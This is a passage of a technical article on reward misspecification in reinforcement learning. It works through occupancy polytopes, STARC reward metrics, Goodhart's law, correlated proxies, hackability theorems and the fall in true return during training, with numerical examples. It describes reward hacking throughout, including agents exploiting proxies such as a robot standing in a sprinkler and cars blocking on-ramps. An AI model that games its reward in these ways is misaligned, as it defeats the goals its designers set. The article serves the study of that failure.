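Suppose every episode starts in a lobby, where one action leads to room L and the other to room M, and the agent then stays in its room forever. At γ = 0.99, it makes one visit to the lobby and 99 discounted visits to the room. The two policies differ only in the action taken in the lobby, but the absolute differences between their state-action visit counts sum to 1 + 1 + 99 + 99 = 200. This is the largest possible difference at this discount factor, because each policy's discounted visits total 100 and the two policies have no state-action pairs in common.

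If L gives 0.01 more reward per step than M, the return gap is 0.99, and errors of 0.005 per entry are enough to close it. If only the two lobby entries could be wrong, the difference between them would have to shift by the full 0.99. Small errors can flip the choice because they occur everywhere the agent goes afterwards.

The Euclidean distance also depends on how widely the agent spreads its visits. If each room is a single state, the distance is 140. If each room is instead an area of 100 states that the agent visits equally often, the distance falls to 14, although the sum of differences is still 200. The smallest change that flips the optimum then has Euclidean length 0.07 instead of 0.007, but it still alters each entry by only about 0.005, now across about 200 entries. In a large environment, tiny errors in each entry may therefore add up to an overall error that looks substantial,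 so the per-entry figure is easier to interpret.

The identity behind the advantage test also gives the regret that a flip causes. Advantages measured against the true optimum are all zero or negative, and another policy's regret is minus their sum over its discounted visits. The proxy's optimum loses 0.05 on each of its fifty discounted visits to Y, so its regret is 2.5.

Hidajat uses the same sum for problems with a fixed number of steps H. If the agent takes a wrong turn at step h, and loses an amount m at that step and at every later one, the total loss is

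(H − h + 1) m.

With twenty steps, a switch at the first step lowers the return by 20m, and a switch at the last lowers it by m. With discounting, a switch at time t lowers the return by mγ^t/(1 − γ). The result comes from a single-author preprint and applies to deterministic environments in which the agent moves through layers of states and never goes back. Hidajat's simulations match the formula to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but this mainly checks the arithmetic, because the simulated tree has the structure that the formula assumes. If the agent could return to the good branch after one step, an early switch would lower the return by about as much as a late one.

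Hidajat also builds two environments in which a single entry changes by the same amount, m(H − 1), but the resulting losses differ by a factor of almost H − 1. In the first, a penalty of this size keeps the agent off a route that otherwise has no penalty, and the alternative carries a penalty of m per step. When the large penalty is removed, an agent that stays on the alternative loses nearly m(H − 1). In the second, the changed entry affects only the last step. Most of the change closes an existing gap, so the agent loses only m by keeping its old action.

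The loss does not exceed the change in the reward in either environment. If an agent visits each state at most once per episode, an error of size c in one entry can't cause a loss greater than c. A small error can cause a large loss only if it affects many entries or the agent keeps returning to the same one.

### The optimal policy jumps, but its value does not

A flip between two policies that are nearly tied under the true reward does little harm. If the true gap in Y were 0.0001, a proxy that got the gap's sign wrong would still move the optimum 70.7 units across the polytope, but the true return would fall by only 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005.

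The best achievable return also changes continuously with the reward, because changing each reward entry by at most ε changes the optimal value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ). To derive this bound, Xu lets q be the largest change in the optimal value of any action. The immediate reward contributes at most ε to this change and the discounted value of the next state contributes at most γq, so q ≤ ε + γq, which gives q ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

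This compares the best return under one reward with the best return under another. Someone who deploys the proxy's optimal policy wants to know its return under the true reward, and that return can jump. If the true reward stays fixed, the true return stays at 1.5 as the proxy's gap in Y falls from 0.05 towards zero, then drops to −1.0 as soon as the gap is negative.

We can still limit the size of the drop. Write R for the true reward, R̂ for the proxy, and η* and η̂ for their optimal corners. The regret is

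R · (η* − η̂) = (R − R̂) · (η* − η̂) + R̂ · (η* − η̂).

The last term is zero or negative, because η̂ is the best corner under R̂. Hence

regret ≤ ‖R − R̂‖ · ‖η* − η̂‖.

The regret is at most the size of the reward change times the distance the optimum moves. If we only know that each entry is off by at most ε, the bound is ε times the sum of the differences in visit counts. In the example, both bounds equal 5.0 (0.0707 × 70.7 and 0.05 × 100).

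The actual regret is 2.5. The rest of the bound comes from the term we dropped, which is how much more the proxy's optimal policy earns than the true optimal policy under the proxy reward, also 2.5. For a proxy only just on the wrong side of the boundary, this term is almost zero, the reward change is about 0.035, and the bound of 2.5 is nearly exact.

Since the dropped term depends only on the proxy, we can put it back without knowing the true reward. Suppose the true reward lies within a distance r of the proxy. Then the amount by which a rival corner η′ can truly beat η̂ is at most

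r · ‖η′ − η̂‖ − R̂ · (η̂ − η′).

With r = 0.0707, this comes to 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5 for the corner that takes a in both states, and 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 for the one that takes b in X and a in Y. The remaining corner cannot become optimal. So the worst-case loss computed from the proxy equals the actual loss. Unlike the search for the smallest flipping change, this calculation must include distant corners, because mistakes in several states can add up. In a large environment we usually have to use a simpler upper bound.

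One such bound uses the angle. We can rescale the proxy so that the two projected rewards have the same length ρ, since this leaves its optimal policy unchanged. Two vectors of length ρ at an angle θ are 2ρ sin(θ/2) apart. If D is the diameter of the polytope, meaning the largest distance between any two of its points, then

regret ≤ 2 sin(θ/2) · ρ · D.

In the example, this is 0.0999 × 0.708 × 70.7, or 5.0 again. (If we scale the proxy to be as close as possible to the true reward, we can replace 2 sin(θ/2) with the smaller sin θ for angles up to 90 degrees.) In any fixed environment, the regret therefore shrinks to zero as the angle does, but a larger D requires a smaller angle to guarantee the same limit on regret.

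### The guarantees of the STARC metrics

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees of this type for a family of distances between rewards, called STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics. A STARC metric first removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. These are the shaping terms and, when rewards also depend on the next state, any reshuffling of reward among next states that preserves the average. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. The projected angle is one of these metrics, up to constant factors.

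*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that takes half the distance between the two rescaled rewards. For the projected rewards above, this is d = sin(θ/2), which ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for exact opposites. The paper gives a value of about 0.5 for perpendicular rewards, but half the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 0.71, so a score of 0.6 means an angle below 90 degrees. In the example, d is 0.05.

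The main guarantee covers any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Moving from π₁ to π₂ then costs at most

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where J is the true return and U is a constant. This includes the move from the true optimum to the proxy's optimum, but also every smaller step that the proxy approves of. The bound contains the range of true return, from the worst policy to the best, because the size of a loss means little on its own. Losing 2.5 is trivial if returns vary by thousands, but in the example the best and worst policies differ by only 3.0.

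Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the proxy ranks in this way, the loss is at least L · (max J − min J) · d, where L is another positive constant. Any distance that satisfies both bounds can differ from a STARC metric only by constant factors, so they conclude that nobody should expect to improve on these metrics substantially. However, the pair in the lower bound need not include either reward's optimal policy. Two rewards in the same normal cone can be some distance apart and still have the same optimal policy.

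The constants U and L depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. In the proof, U includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which comes from adding up errors over time, and a second factor that converts the size of the reward into the range of return. L includes the diameter of a ball that fits inside the polytope. U is therefore large and L is small when the polytope is long and thin.

With d = sin(θ/2), we can find a value for U from the shape of the polytope. The range of return is ρ times the polytope's width in the direction of the projected reward, so it is at least ρ times the smallest width W. Dividing the angular bound by this gives

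U = 2D / W.

In the example, D is 70.7 and W is 0.707, so U is 200. No smaller constant would work for all pairs of rewards in this environment. With d = 0.05, the upper bound on the loss is ten times the range of return, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed the range. The largest circle that fits inside the rectangle has a diameter of 0.707, which guarantees a loss of at least about 0.1% of the range for some pair of policies. The proxy's optimum loses 83% of the range.

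Even so, the theory improves on earlier measures. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, ignores the environment's transitions. Its regret bound is proportional to the size of the reward table, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards with opposite rankings of policies can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero. They take two opposite rewards, shrink them, and add the same large term to both. The term only redistributes reward among next states, so it does not affect the ranking, but EPIC does not remove it.

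STARC metrics also correlated more strongly with regret than EPIC did in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same norms. A different choice of norms raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

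So in random environments, a small distance is a fairly good sign that little will go wrong. But random transitions tend to move the agent around whichever actions it takes, so these environments probably contain few states like Y, where the agent stays permanently. The correlation may be weaker in environments with such traps.

The distance can also be hard to estimate. Skalse and colleagues tried a STARC metric on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, and estimated distances from samples because the environment is continuous. They got 0.90 for the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is zero and exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still put the alternative rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version to the negated one, so they could help to choose between proxies, but they would be useless in a regret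 bound.

### When a small angle costs most of the return

The two-state example shows that a small angle between rewards can still lead to a large loss, depending on the environment. If we keep both reward tables fixed and vary only the discount factor, the angle stays at 5.7 degrees, and an error of 0.025 per entry is always enough to flip the optimum. But the long side of the rectangle grows from 1.4 at γ = 0.5 to 70.7 at γ = 0.99, and the loss grows with it.

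| γ | Visits to Y | True return lost | Range of true return | Share of range lost | Upper bound from the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 9% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 83% | 999% |

The proxy is always right at X, which gains 0.5, and always wrong at Y, which loses 0.05 per discounted visit. As γ approaches 1, the visits to Y grow without limit and the share lost approaches 100%. The last column, U times d, is informative at γ = 0.5, but from γ = 0.9 onwards it doesn't rule out losing the entire range. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% at γ = 0.99 from the angle alone would require an angle below 0.06 degrees.

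In experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found that optimizing a proxy too far did less harm when the agents were myopic, meaning that they discounted the future heavily. But lowering the discount factor also changes the task. An agent that gives little weight to future rewards may fail at anything that needs patience, even with a perfect reward.

The angle is a poor guide to the loss from a flip because it ignores how far the polytope extends in each direction. The true reward is within 2.9 degrees of the short side, yet the choice in Y accounts for 2.5 of the 3.0 points between the best and worst policies.

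A different member of the STARC family takes the lengths into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of return is a valid measure of a reward's size once the irrelevant parts are removed. We can therefore divide each reward by its own range, subtract one from the other, and take the range of the difference as the distance. The same derivation then gives a regret bound with U = 1 in every environment, because the distance already includes the shape of the polytope. In the example, this distance is 0.18 at γ = 0.5, 0.67 at γ = 0.9 and 1.67 at γ = 0.99, out of a maximum of 2. Each figure is twice the share of the range that the agent loses.

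The calculation requires the highest and lowest return under each of three rewards: the true one, the proxy and the rescaled difference. Finding them takes six linear programmes, which are easy to solve in a small environment. The calculation also requires a candidate for the true reward. Someone without a single candidate can repeat it with several plausible ones. A large distance for any of them is cause for concern, however small the angle.

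## Checking a proxy that agrees with the true reward on the data

People who train a reward model have human judgements about some states and actions, but not the true reward table. They test the model on judgements held back from training. The test result is an average over the held-back data, such as the mean error or the share of comparisons the model gets right. A mistake about a state-action pair that rarely appears in the data therefore barely changes the result, even if the trained agent will spend most of its time there.

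### How the data weight each error

Write ν(s,a) for the share of the data that comes from each state-action pair. The mean squared error of a proxy R̂ on the data is

Σ ν(s,a) (R̂(s,a) − R(s,a))².

The error in a policy's return is Σ η(s,a)(R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)), which weights the reward error at each state-action pair by how often the policy visits it, η(s,a), instead of by its share of the data, ν(s,a). If ν and η differ a lot, a proxy can fit the data very well and still estimate the policy's return very badly.

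Suppose the data for the two-state example come almost entirely from X, with both actions sampled equally often in each state. The table compares this dataset with one that contains nothing from Y and one collected by the uniform policy, which chooses each action with equal probability. Nearly half of the uniform policy's visits are to the terminal state, where both rewards are zero.

| Data | Share from Y | Correlation of the two rewards | Squared error as a share of the true reward's variance | Share of true range lost |
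|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 0% | 1 | 0% | 83% |
| Almost all from X | 1% | 0.99995 | 0.01% | 83% |
| Uniform policy's visits | 50% | 0.6 | 80% | 83% |

The loss is the same in every row because the choice of data doesn't change either reward. Testing the proxy on comparisons would be no more informative. If annotators compare the two actions within a state, and 1% of the comparisons come from Y, the proxy gets 99% of them right.

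We can also calculate how small an average error has to be to rule out a flip. The smallest change that makes a rival corner η′ tie with the optimum η* is again their return gap G divided by a distance. But if we measure the change by its root-mean-square size on the data, we have to divide each squared difference in visits by that pair's share of the data, which gives

G / √( Σ (η′(s,a) − η*(s,a))² / ν(s,a) ).

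With 1% of the data from Y, an error of 0.0025 is enough to flip the choice in Y, but flipping the choice in X takes an error of about 0.5. The true reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 on these data, so an error of half a percent of that can change the optimal policy. The error needed to flip the choice in Y is proportional to the square root of Y's share of the data. If that share is zero, a proxy with no error on the data can still flip the choice in Y.

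*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of methods that fit rewards to human judgements, makes the same point about language models. Optimisation shifts the language model towards outputs that were rare or absent in the comparison data, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a mismatch between the policy that supplied the data and the policy being trained. It refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This can help only if the data contains such examples.

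*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that comparing average rewards on held-out data misses errors among the highest rewards, which influence optimisation most. It proposes comparing the whole distributions of proxy and true rewards instead. In the two-state example, this would find no difference on any of the three data sets, because the proxy and true reward tables contain the same numbers with the same frequencies, and the proxy only assigns two of them to the wrong actions. A difference would appear once the policy began to favour b in Y, so repeating the comparison during training, as the paper does, is a better test than comparing once at the start.

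### Whether the data cover the optimum

The true optimum spends half of its discounted visits on action a in Y, a hundred times that pair's 0.5% share of the data in the second row of the table. Researchers who study learning from a fixed data set summarise such ratios in a concentrability coefficient, which measures how far the optimal policy's visits depart from the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the coefficient is infinite, because the optimal policy goes somewhere the data don't cover, no method can reliably improve the policy from the data alone.

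Collecting more labels does not fix this if they all come from the same pool of situations. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies which items in a fixed pool people should label, and describes each situation by a list of features. If the optimal policy depends on a combination of features that the pool does not cover, no choice of labels can recover that policy. If the data come only from X, people could label every item perfectly and still learn nothing about the choice in Y.

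Computing the concentrability coefficient exactly requires knowing the true optimum. But we know the proxy's optimal policy, so we can compute the same ratios for it before deployment. That policy takes b in Y, and this pair is also a hundred times as common in its visits as in the data. A high ratio means the test is weak evidence about this policy. It doesn't show that the policy is bad, since the true optimum has the same ratio.

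### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands Garrabrant's earlier taxonomy of four ways this can happen. In the paper's basic model, someone wants a high value of a goal G but can only select cases by whether a proxy M exceeds a threshold.

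In regressional Goodhart, M is G plus random noise. Cases with a high M tend to have lucky noise, so M overstates G, but a higher threshold still gives a higher G on average. In extremal Goodhart, a higher threshold moves the selection into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. (The other two kinds are causal Goodhart, where the intervention itself breaks the link, and adversarial Goodhart, where other agents with different goals exploit the proxy.)

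Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is a simplification that works only in the observed range. For example, someone may fit a straight line because the curvature is too small to notice within that range, although it dominates further out. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at extreme values. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit may read too low in a storm, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at that limit.

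*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when more selection is actively harmful. The effect is weak if the proxy's error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the cases with the highest proxy values.

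### What the corners explain

Returns in a finite environment are bounded, so they have no infinite tail. But an optimiser still ends up far from ordinary cases, because it picks a policy at a corner of the polytope. That policy is deterministic, so it can make long sequences of choices that a more random policy almost never makes.

Suppose an agent has five actions and can reach a certain room only by making ten particular moves in a row from the start of the episode. Once there, it stays forever. At γ = 0.99, a policy that makes all ten moves has 90 of its 100 discounted visits in the room. The uniform policy reaches the room in about one episode in ten million. A million independent samples from the uniform policy's discounted visits would contain on average 0.09 from the room, so there is a 91% chance that they contain none.

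Suppose the true reward is 0 in the room and 1 per step everywhere else, but the proxy gives 2 in the room. On most data sets of this size, the proxy would match the true reward on every sample. The proxy's optimal policy would make the ten moves and earn a true return of 9.6, while any policy that stays out of the room earns 100.

In the two-state example, the proxy fails without the agent going anywhere unusual, because every policy makes 50 discounted visits to Y. The problem is only that the data came from X. If we draw the probabilities p and q of taking action a in X and Y at random, the true and proxy returns of the resulting policies have a correlation of −0.92. Running a few random policies and measuring their true returns would therefore reveal the problem quickly. The same test would almost certainly miss the room at the end of the ten moves.

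The true reward's optimum is also a corner and may be just as far from the data, so a corner is not bad in itself. The loss from optimizing a proxy depends on where the proxy's error lies. Suppose a different proxy is right about Y but swaps the two entries for X. On the data with 1% from Y, its correlation with the true reward is −0.99995. Yet its optimal policy, which takes b in X and a in Y, returns 1.0, only 17% of the range below the best possible return.

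A small correction in the right place can therefore be enough. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) observe that a hand-written reward may lead to very poor behaviour even though correcting it on a few transitions would restore optimal performance. They attribute many failures to people misjudging the cumulative effect of small rewards, which is what goes wrong in Y. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction from the answers. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

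The two-state example shows why the reference policy is useful. If we checked only what the proxy's optimal policy does, we would find that b in Y is worth −0.025, not the 0.025 the proxy gives it. After this correction, the proxy gives −0.025 for both actions in Y, which puts it on the switching boundary. To learn that a is better, we also need data from a policy that takes a in Y.

### A proxy that correlates under a reference policy

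*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines some failures of this kind. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match their goal under some familiar distribution of behaviour, such as typical human driving. The paper represents this distribution by a reference policy, which it calls the base policy. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for it.

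The two-state example meets this definition with the uniform policy as the reference. The correlation is 0.6, and optimising the proxy lowers the true return from 0 to −1.0. (Laidlaw and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ, so on their scale the return falls to −0.01.)

They test the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The trained policy makes some cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions, and in a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts the cost of insulin before the patient's health. In the fourth environment, they train a language model on a small reward model and use a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot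 is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

The proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy in all five. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
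| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Laidlaw and colleagues took the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments from earlier work that had presented them as examples of reward hacking. Their results therefore show that the definition covers recognized cases, but not how often a correlated proxy fails.

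The definition has the advantage of allowing the two rewards to differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy rarely visits. Earlier work on robust decision-making assumed that no entry is off by more than a fixed amount, which Laidlaw and colleagues found unrealistic. But allowing such large differences also means that a positive correlation guarantees very little. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward on pairs that the reference policy never visits, so it can be arbitrarily bad there.

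For a policy that visits only pairs the reference policy also visits, Liu and colleagues derive the lowest true return consistent with a given correlation and with the true reward's mean and spread under the reference policy. For the proxy's optimum in the two-state example, where the correlation is 0.6, their formula gives exactly −1.0, so the example is a worst case for that correlation. The formula also shows that a correlation above about 0.85 under the uniform policy's visits would guarantee that the proxy's optimum beats the uniform policy. The correlation of 0.99995 on the data from X gives no such guarantee, because it was not measured under the uniform policy's visits.

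Laidlaw and colleagues describe reward hacking as a breakdown, under optimisation, of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but their formal definition does not require the correlation to break down. In the two-state example, the correlation is 0.78 under the proxy's optimal policy, higher than under the uniform policy. The rare visits to X, where both rewards are large and equal, keep it high. The agent loses 0.025 on each visit to Y, but it nearly always takes the same action there, so the loss mostly changes the average, which does not affect the correlation. Monitoring the correlation during training would therefore not have revealed the failure.

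Shaping terms can also distort the correlation, because the definition compares the raw rewards rather than the projected ones. If we add the shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in Y to both rewards, the correlation under the uniform policy rises from 0.6 to 0.99998. If we instead use the true reward plus the shaping term as the proxy, its correlation with the true reward is 0.008, even though this proxy ranks every policy correctly.

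The choice of reference policy matters too. If the reference policy takes b in both states, its true return is −1.5 and the two rewards correlate at 0.78 under its visits. Optimising the proxy then raises the true return to −1.0, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition. The resulting policy still falls short of the true optimum by 83% of the range of true returns. The definition compares optimising the proxy with keeping the reference policy, which is useful only if people would accept the reference policy.

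### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A stricter requirement would be that improving the proxy return never lowers the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable on a set of policies if no policy in the set has a higher return than another under one reward and a lower return under the other. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other, so an unhackable proxy could in principle be a simplified version of the true reward.

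They prove that when a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A set contains an open set if, for some policy in it, it also includes every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The result holds for any finite environment in which every state is reachable.

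The polytope gives a short proof. An open set of policies fills a small region of the polytope, with room to move in every direction the polytope allows. Suppose the projected true reward and the projected proxy are scaled to length one, and the angle between them is θ. A step in the direction of the proxy minus the true reward changes the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to −(1 − cos θ). So whenever θ is not zero, some small step within the region raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

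The set of all policies contains an open set, and so do smaller sets that might seem safer. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, and to the set of policies that are almost deterministic. Training an agent well, or with only a little randomness, is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem.

On a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, useful simplifications do exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a policy that cleans more of the first two rooms never has a lower true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning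 both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot can randomise, even the first proxy is hackable. It ranks cleaning only the attic above always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time, although their true returns are 1 and 1.9.

In the two-state example, a proxy with the correct gap of 0.05 in Y and a gap of zero in X does not distinguish between the actions in X, but it never reverses the true order of two deterministic policies. If the proxy's gap in X is 5 instead of 1, it still never reverses the order, but it ties "a in X, b in Y" with "b in X, a in Y". At any larger gap in X, the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

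Skalse and colleagues claim that any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts allows such a simplification, or at least some other unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward that is not constant across the policies can only rank them in one order or its reverse. If the true reward also distinguishes them, the proxy must therefore agree with it completely or contradict it completely. The four corners of the rectangle are not on one line, so the corrected theorem applies to them.

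Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive to be useful, since it allows only proxies equivalent to the true reward. They are right for sets of policies that contain an open set. They also define "hackable" differently from Skalse and colleagues. A proxy with gaps of 1,000 in X and 0.0001 in Y has the correct optimal policy, so it is not hackable under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, whatever the reference policy. But it ranks "a in X, b in Y" above "b in X, a in Y", while the true reward ranks them the other way around, so it is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

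We can therefore infer almost nothing about the outcome of training from the fact that a pair of rewards is hackable in this second sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability does not even show whether the resulting policy is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return as evidence of hackability even if the behaviour is so complex that no agent would find it. As they put it, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about simple behaviours with a high true return and a low proxy return. An agent may find these early in training, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as it optimises further.

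## Following a training run to the point where true reward falls

Training moves an agent's policy gradually towards the proxy's optimal policy, and the true return may improve for part of the run before it starts to fall. The Goodhart drop is the fall in true return from its peak during the run to its value once the agent has fully optimised the proxy. We can find out when a drop occurs by tracing the run as a path through the occupancy polytope.

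### Steepest ascent

The easiest path to analyse is steepest ascent, which always moves in the allowed direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path, because these algorithms also climb a gradient.

Inside the polytope, a run can move in any direction along it, so it follows the projected proxy. Eventually some entry of η reaches zero, which means the policy has stopped using some action in some state. The run has then met a side of the polytope and can't continue in the same direction. It drops the part of the proxy that points out through the side and follows the rest, which is the proxy's projection onto that side. When it meets another side, it turns again, and the new direction may lead it away from a side it met earlier. The run stops when no allowed direction raises the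 proxy return. If the proxy has a single optimal policy, the run stops at that policy's vertex.

In the two-state example, a run from the uniform policy has only two segments.

| Point on the run | Distance travelled | Probability of a in X | Probability of a in Y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First side | 0.354 | 1 | 0.49975 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
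| Vertex | 35.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The run first moves almost straight along the short direction of the rectangle, until the policy always takes a in X. Up to this point the true and proxy returns are nearly equal, so someone monitoring both would have no reason to distrust the proxy. The run then turns and follows the long side towards b in Y. The true return peaks after 1% of the total distance, is back at zero when the probability of a in Y has fallen to 0.4, and ends at −1.0. The Goodhart drop is 1.249, or 42% of the range of true returns.

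The choice in X comes first because steepest ascent measures distance through the polytope, where the same change in an action probability moves the policy further in a state with more visits. Each probability therefore changes at a speed proportional to the reward gap divided by the visits. X has twenty times the reward gap of Y and a hundredth of the visits, so the policy in X initially changes 2,000 times as fast.

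### Why the proxy return rises more and more slowly

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never rises along a path of steepest ascent. Suppose the run goes a distance ℓ₁ from A to B, gaining g₁ per unit, then turns and goes a distance ℓ₂ from B to C, gaining g₂ per unit. Because the polytope is convex, the run could have gone straight from A to C. The straight path has the same total gain, g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂, over a distance shorter than ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. If g₂ were at least as large as g₁, this path would gain more than g₁ per unit, and the direction from A to B would not have been the steepest. So g₂ must be smaller than g₁.

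In the example, the gain in proxy return per unit of length falls from 0.708 to 0.035 at the only turn. Most of the total gain still comes after the turn, because the second segment is a hundred times as long as the first.

We can also express this as an angle. If the run's direction makes an angle δ with the projected proxy, the gain per unit of distance is cos δ times the length of the projected proxy. The angle δ is zero on the first segment of a run that starts inside the polytope, and it grows with every turn. The true reward is at an angle θ from the proxy, so its angle to the run's direction can be anything from |δ − θ| to δ + θ. The true return can therefore fall only if δ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. In the example, δ is 87.1 degrees after the turn and θ is 5.7, so the sum is 92.9. (The same condition is the basis for a stopping rule.)

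If θ is below 90 degrees, the first segment must therefore raise the true return. If we know only θ, and every true reward at that angle from the proxy is equally likely, the chance that the true return is falling grows with δ. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why more optimisation makes a drop more likely.

The true return can also rise again after it falls. Suppose the example had a third state that the agent visits as often as Y, and that both rewards favoured the same action there by 0.03. The policy would change more slowly in this state than in Y. It would still be improving there after it had settled on the wrong action in Y, so the true return would rise again towards the end of the run. This recovery would not mean that the proxy had become reliable.

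### When a turn makes the true return fall

To find the exact condition at the first side, let u and w be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, each scaled to length one, and let n be the unit vector that points straight out through the side. After the turn, the run moves in the direction w − (w · n)n. The true return changes in proportion to

u · w − (u · n)(w · n) = cos θ − cos α cos β,

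where α is the angle between the proxy and n, and β is the angle between the true reward and n. The true return falls after the turn exactly when

cos θ < cos α cos β.

In the example, cos θ is 0.9950 and cos α cos β is 0.9975, so the true return falls.

Since cos β is at most 1, the true return can fall only if θ is larger than α. Karwowski and colleagues give this simpler condition. It shows why a small θ helps, since a proxy close to the true reward can cause a fall only at sides it meets almost head-on. However, it does not guarantee a fall. If the true reward had a gap of −0.3 in Y and the proxy kept its gap of −0.05, θ would be 13.8 degrees and α only 2.9 degrees, but the true return would keep rising after the turn because b would be the better action in Y under the true reward.

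In two dimensions, the true return falls if the two rewards lie on opposite sides of n. A reward that points along n gives the side's two corners equal return, so n lies on the switching boundary between them. Because the proxy and the true reward are on opposite sides of this boundary, the run turns towards the corner with the lower true return.

With more dimensions, a run may follow several sides of the polytope at once. The true return then falls if the two rewards, projected onto the face where those sides meet, are more than 90 degrees apart. The last segment normally runs along an edge, since a line across a larger face almost never hits a corner exactly. If every policy visits every state, the policy changes in only one state along that edge. The true return falls on this segment exactly when the two rewards rank the ends of the edge in opposite order.

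Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the turn with a process of two states and two actions at γ = 0.9. They train on two proxies, one of which is halfway between the true reward and the other. With the more distant proxy, the true return rises until the path meets a side and turns towards a different corner from the one the true reward favours. (They describe the halfway proxy as the one at the larger angle from the true reward, which must be a slip.)

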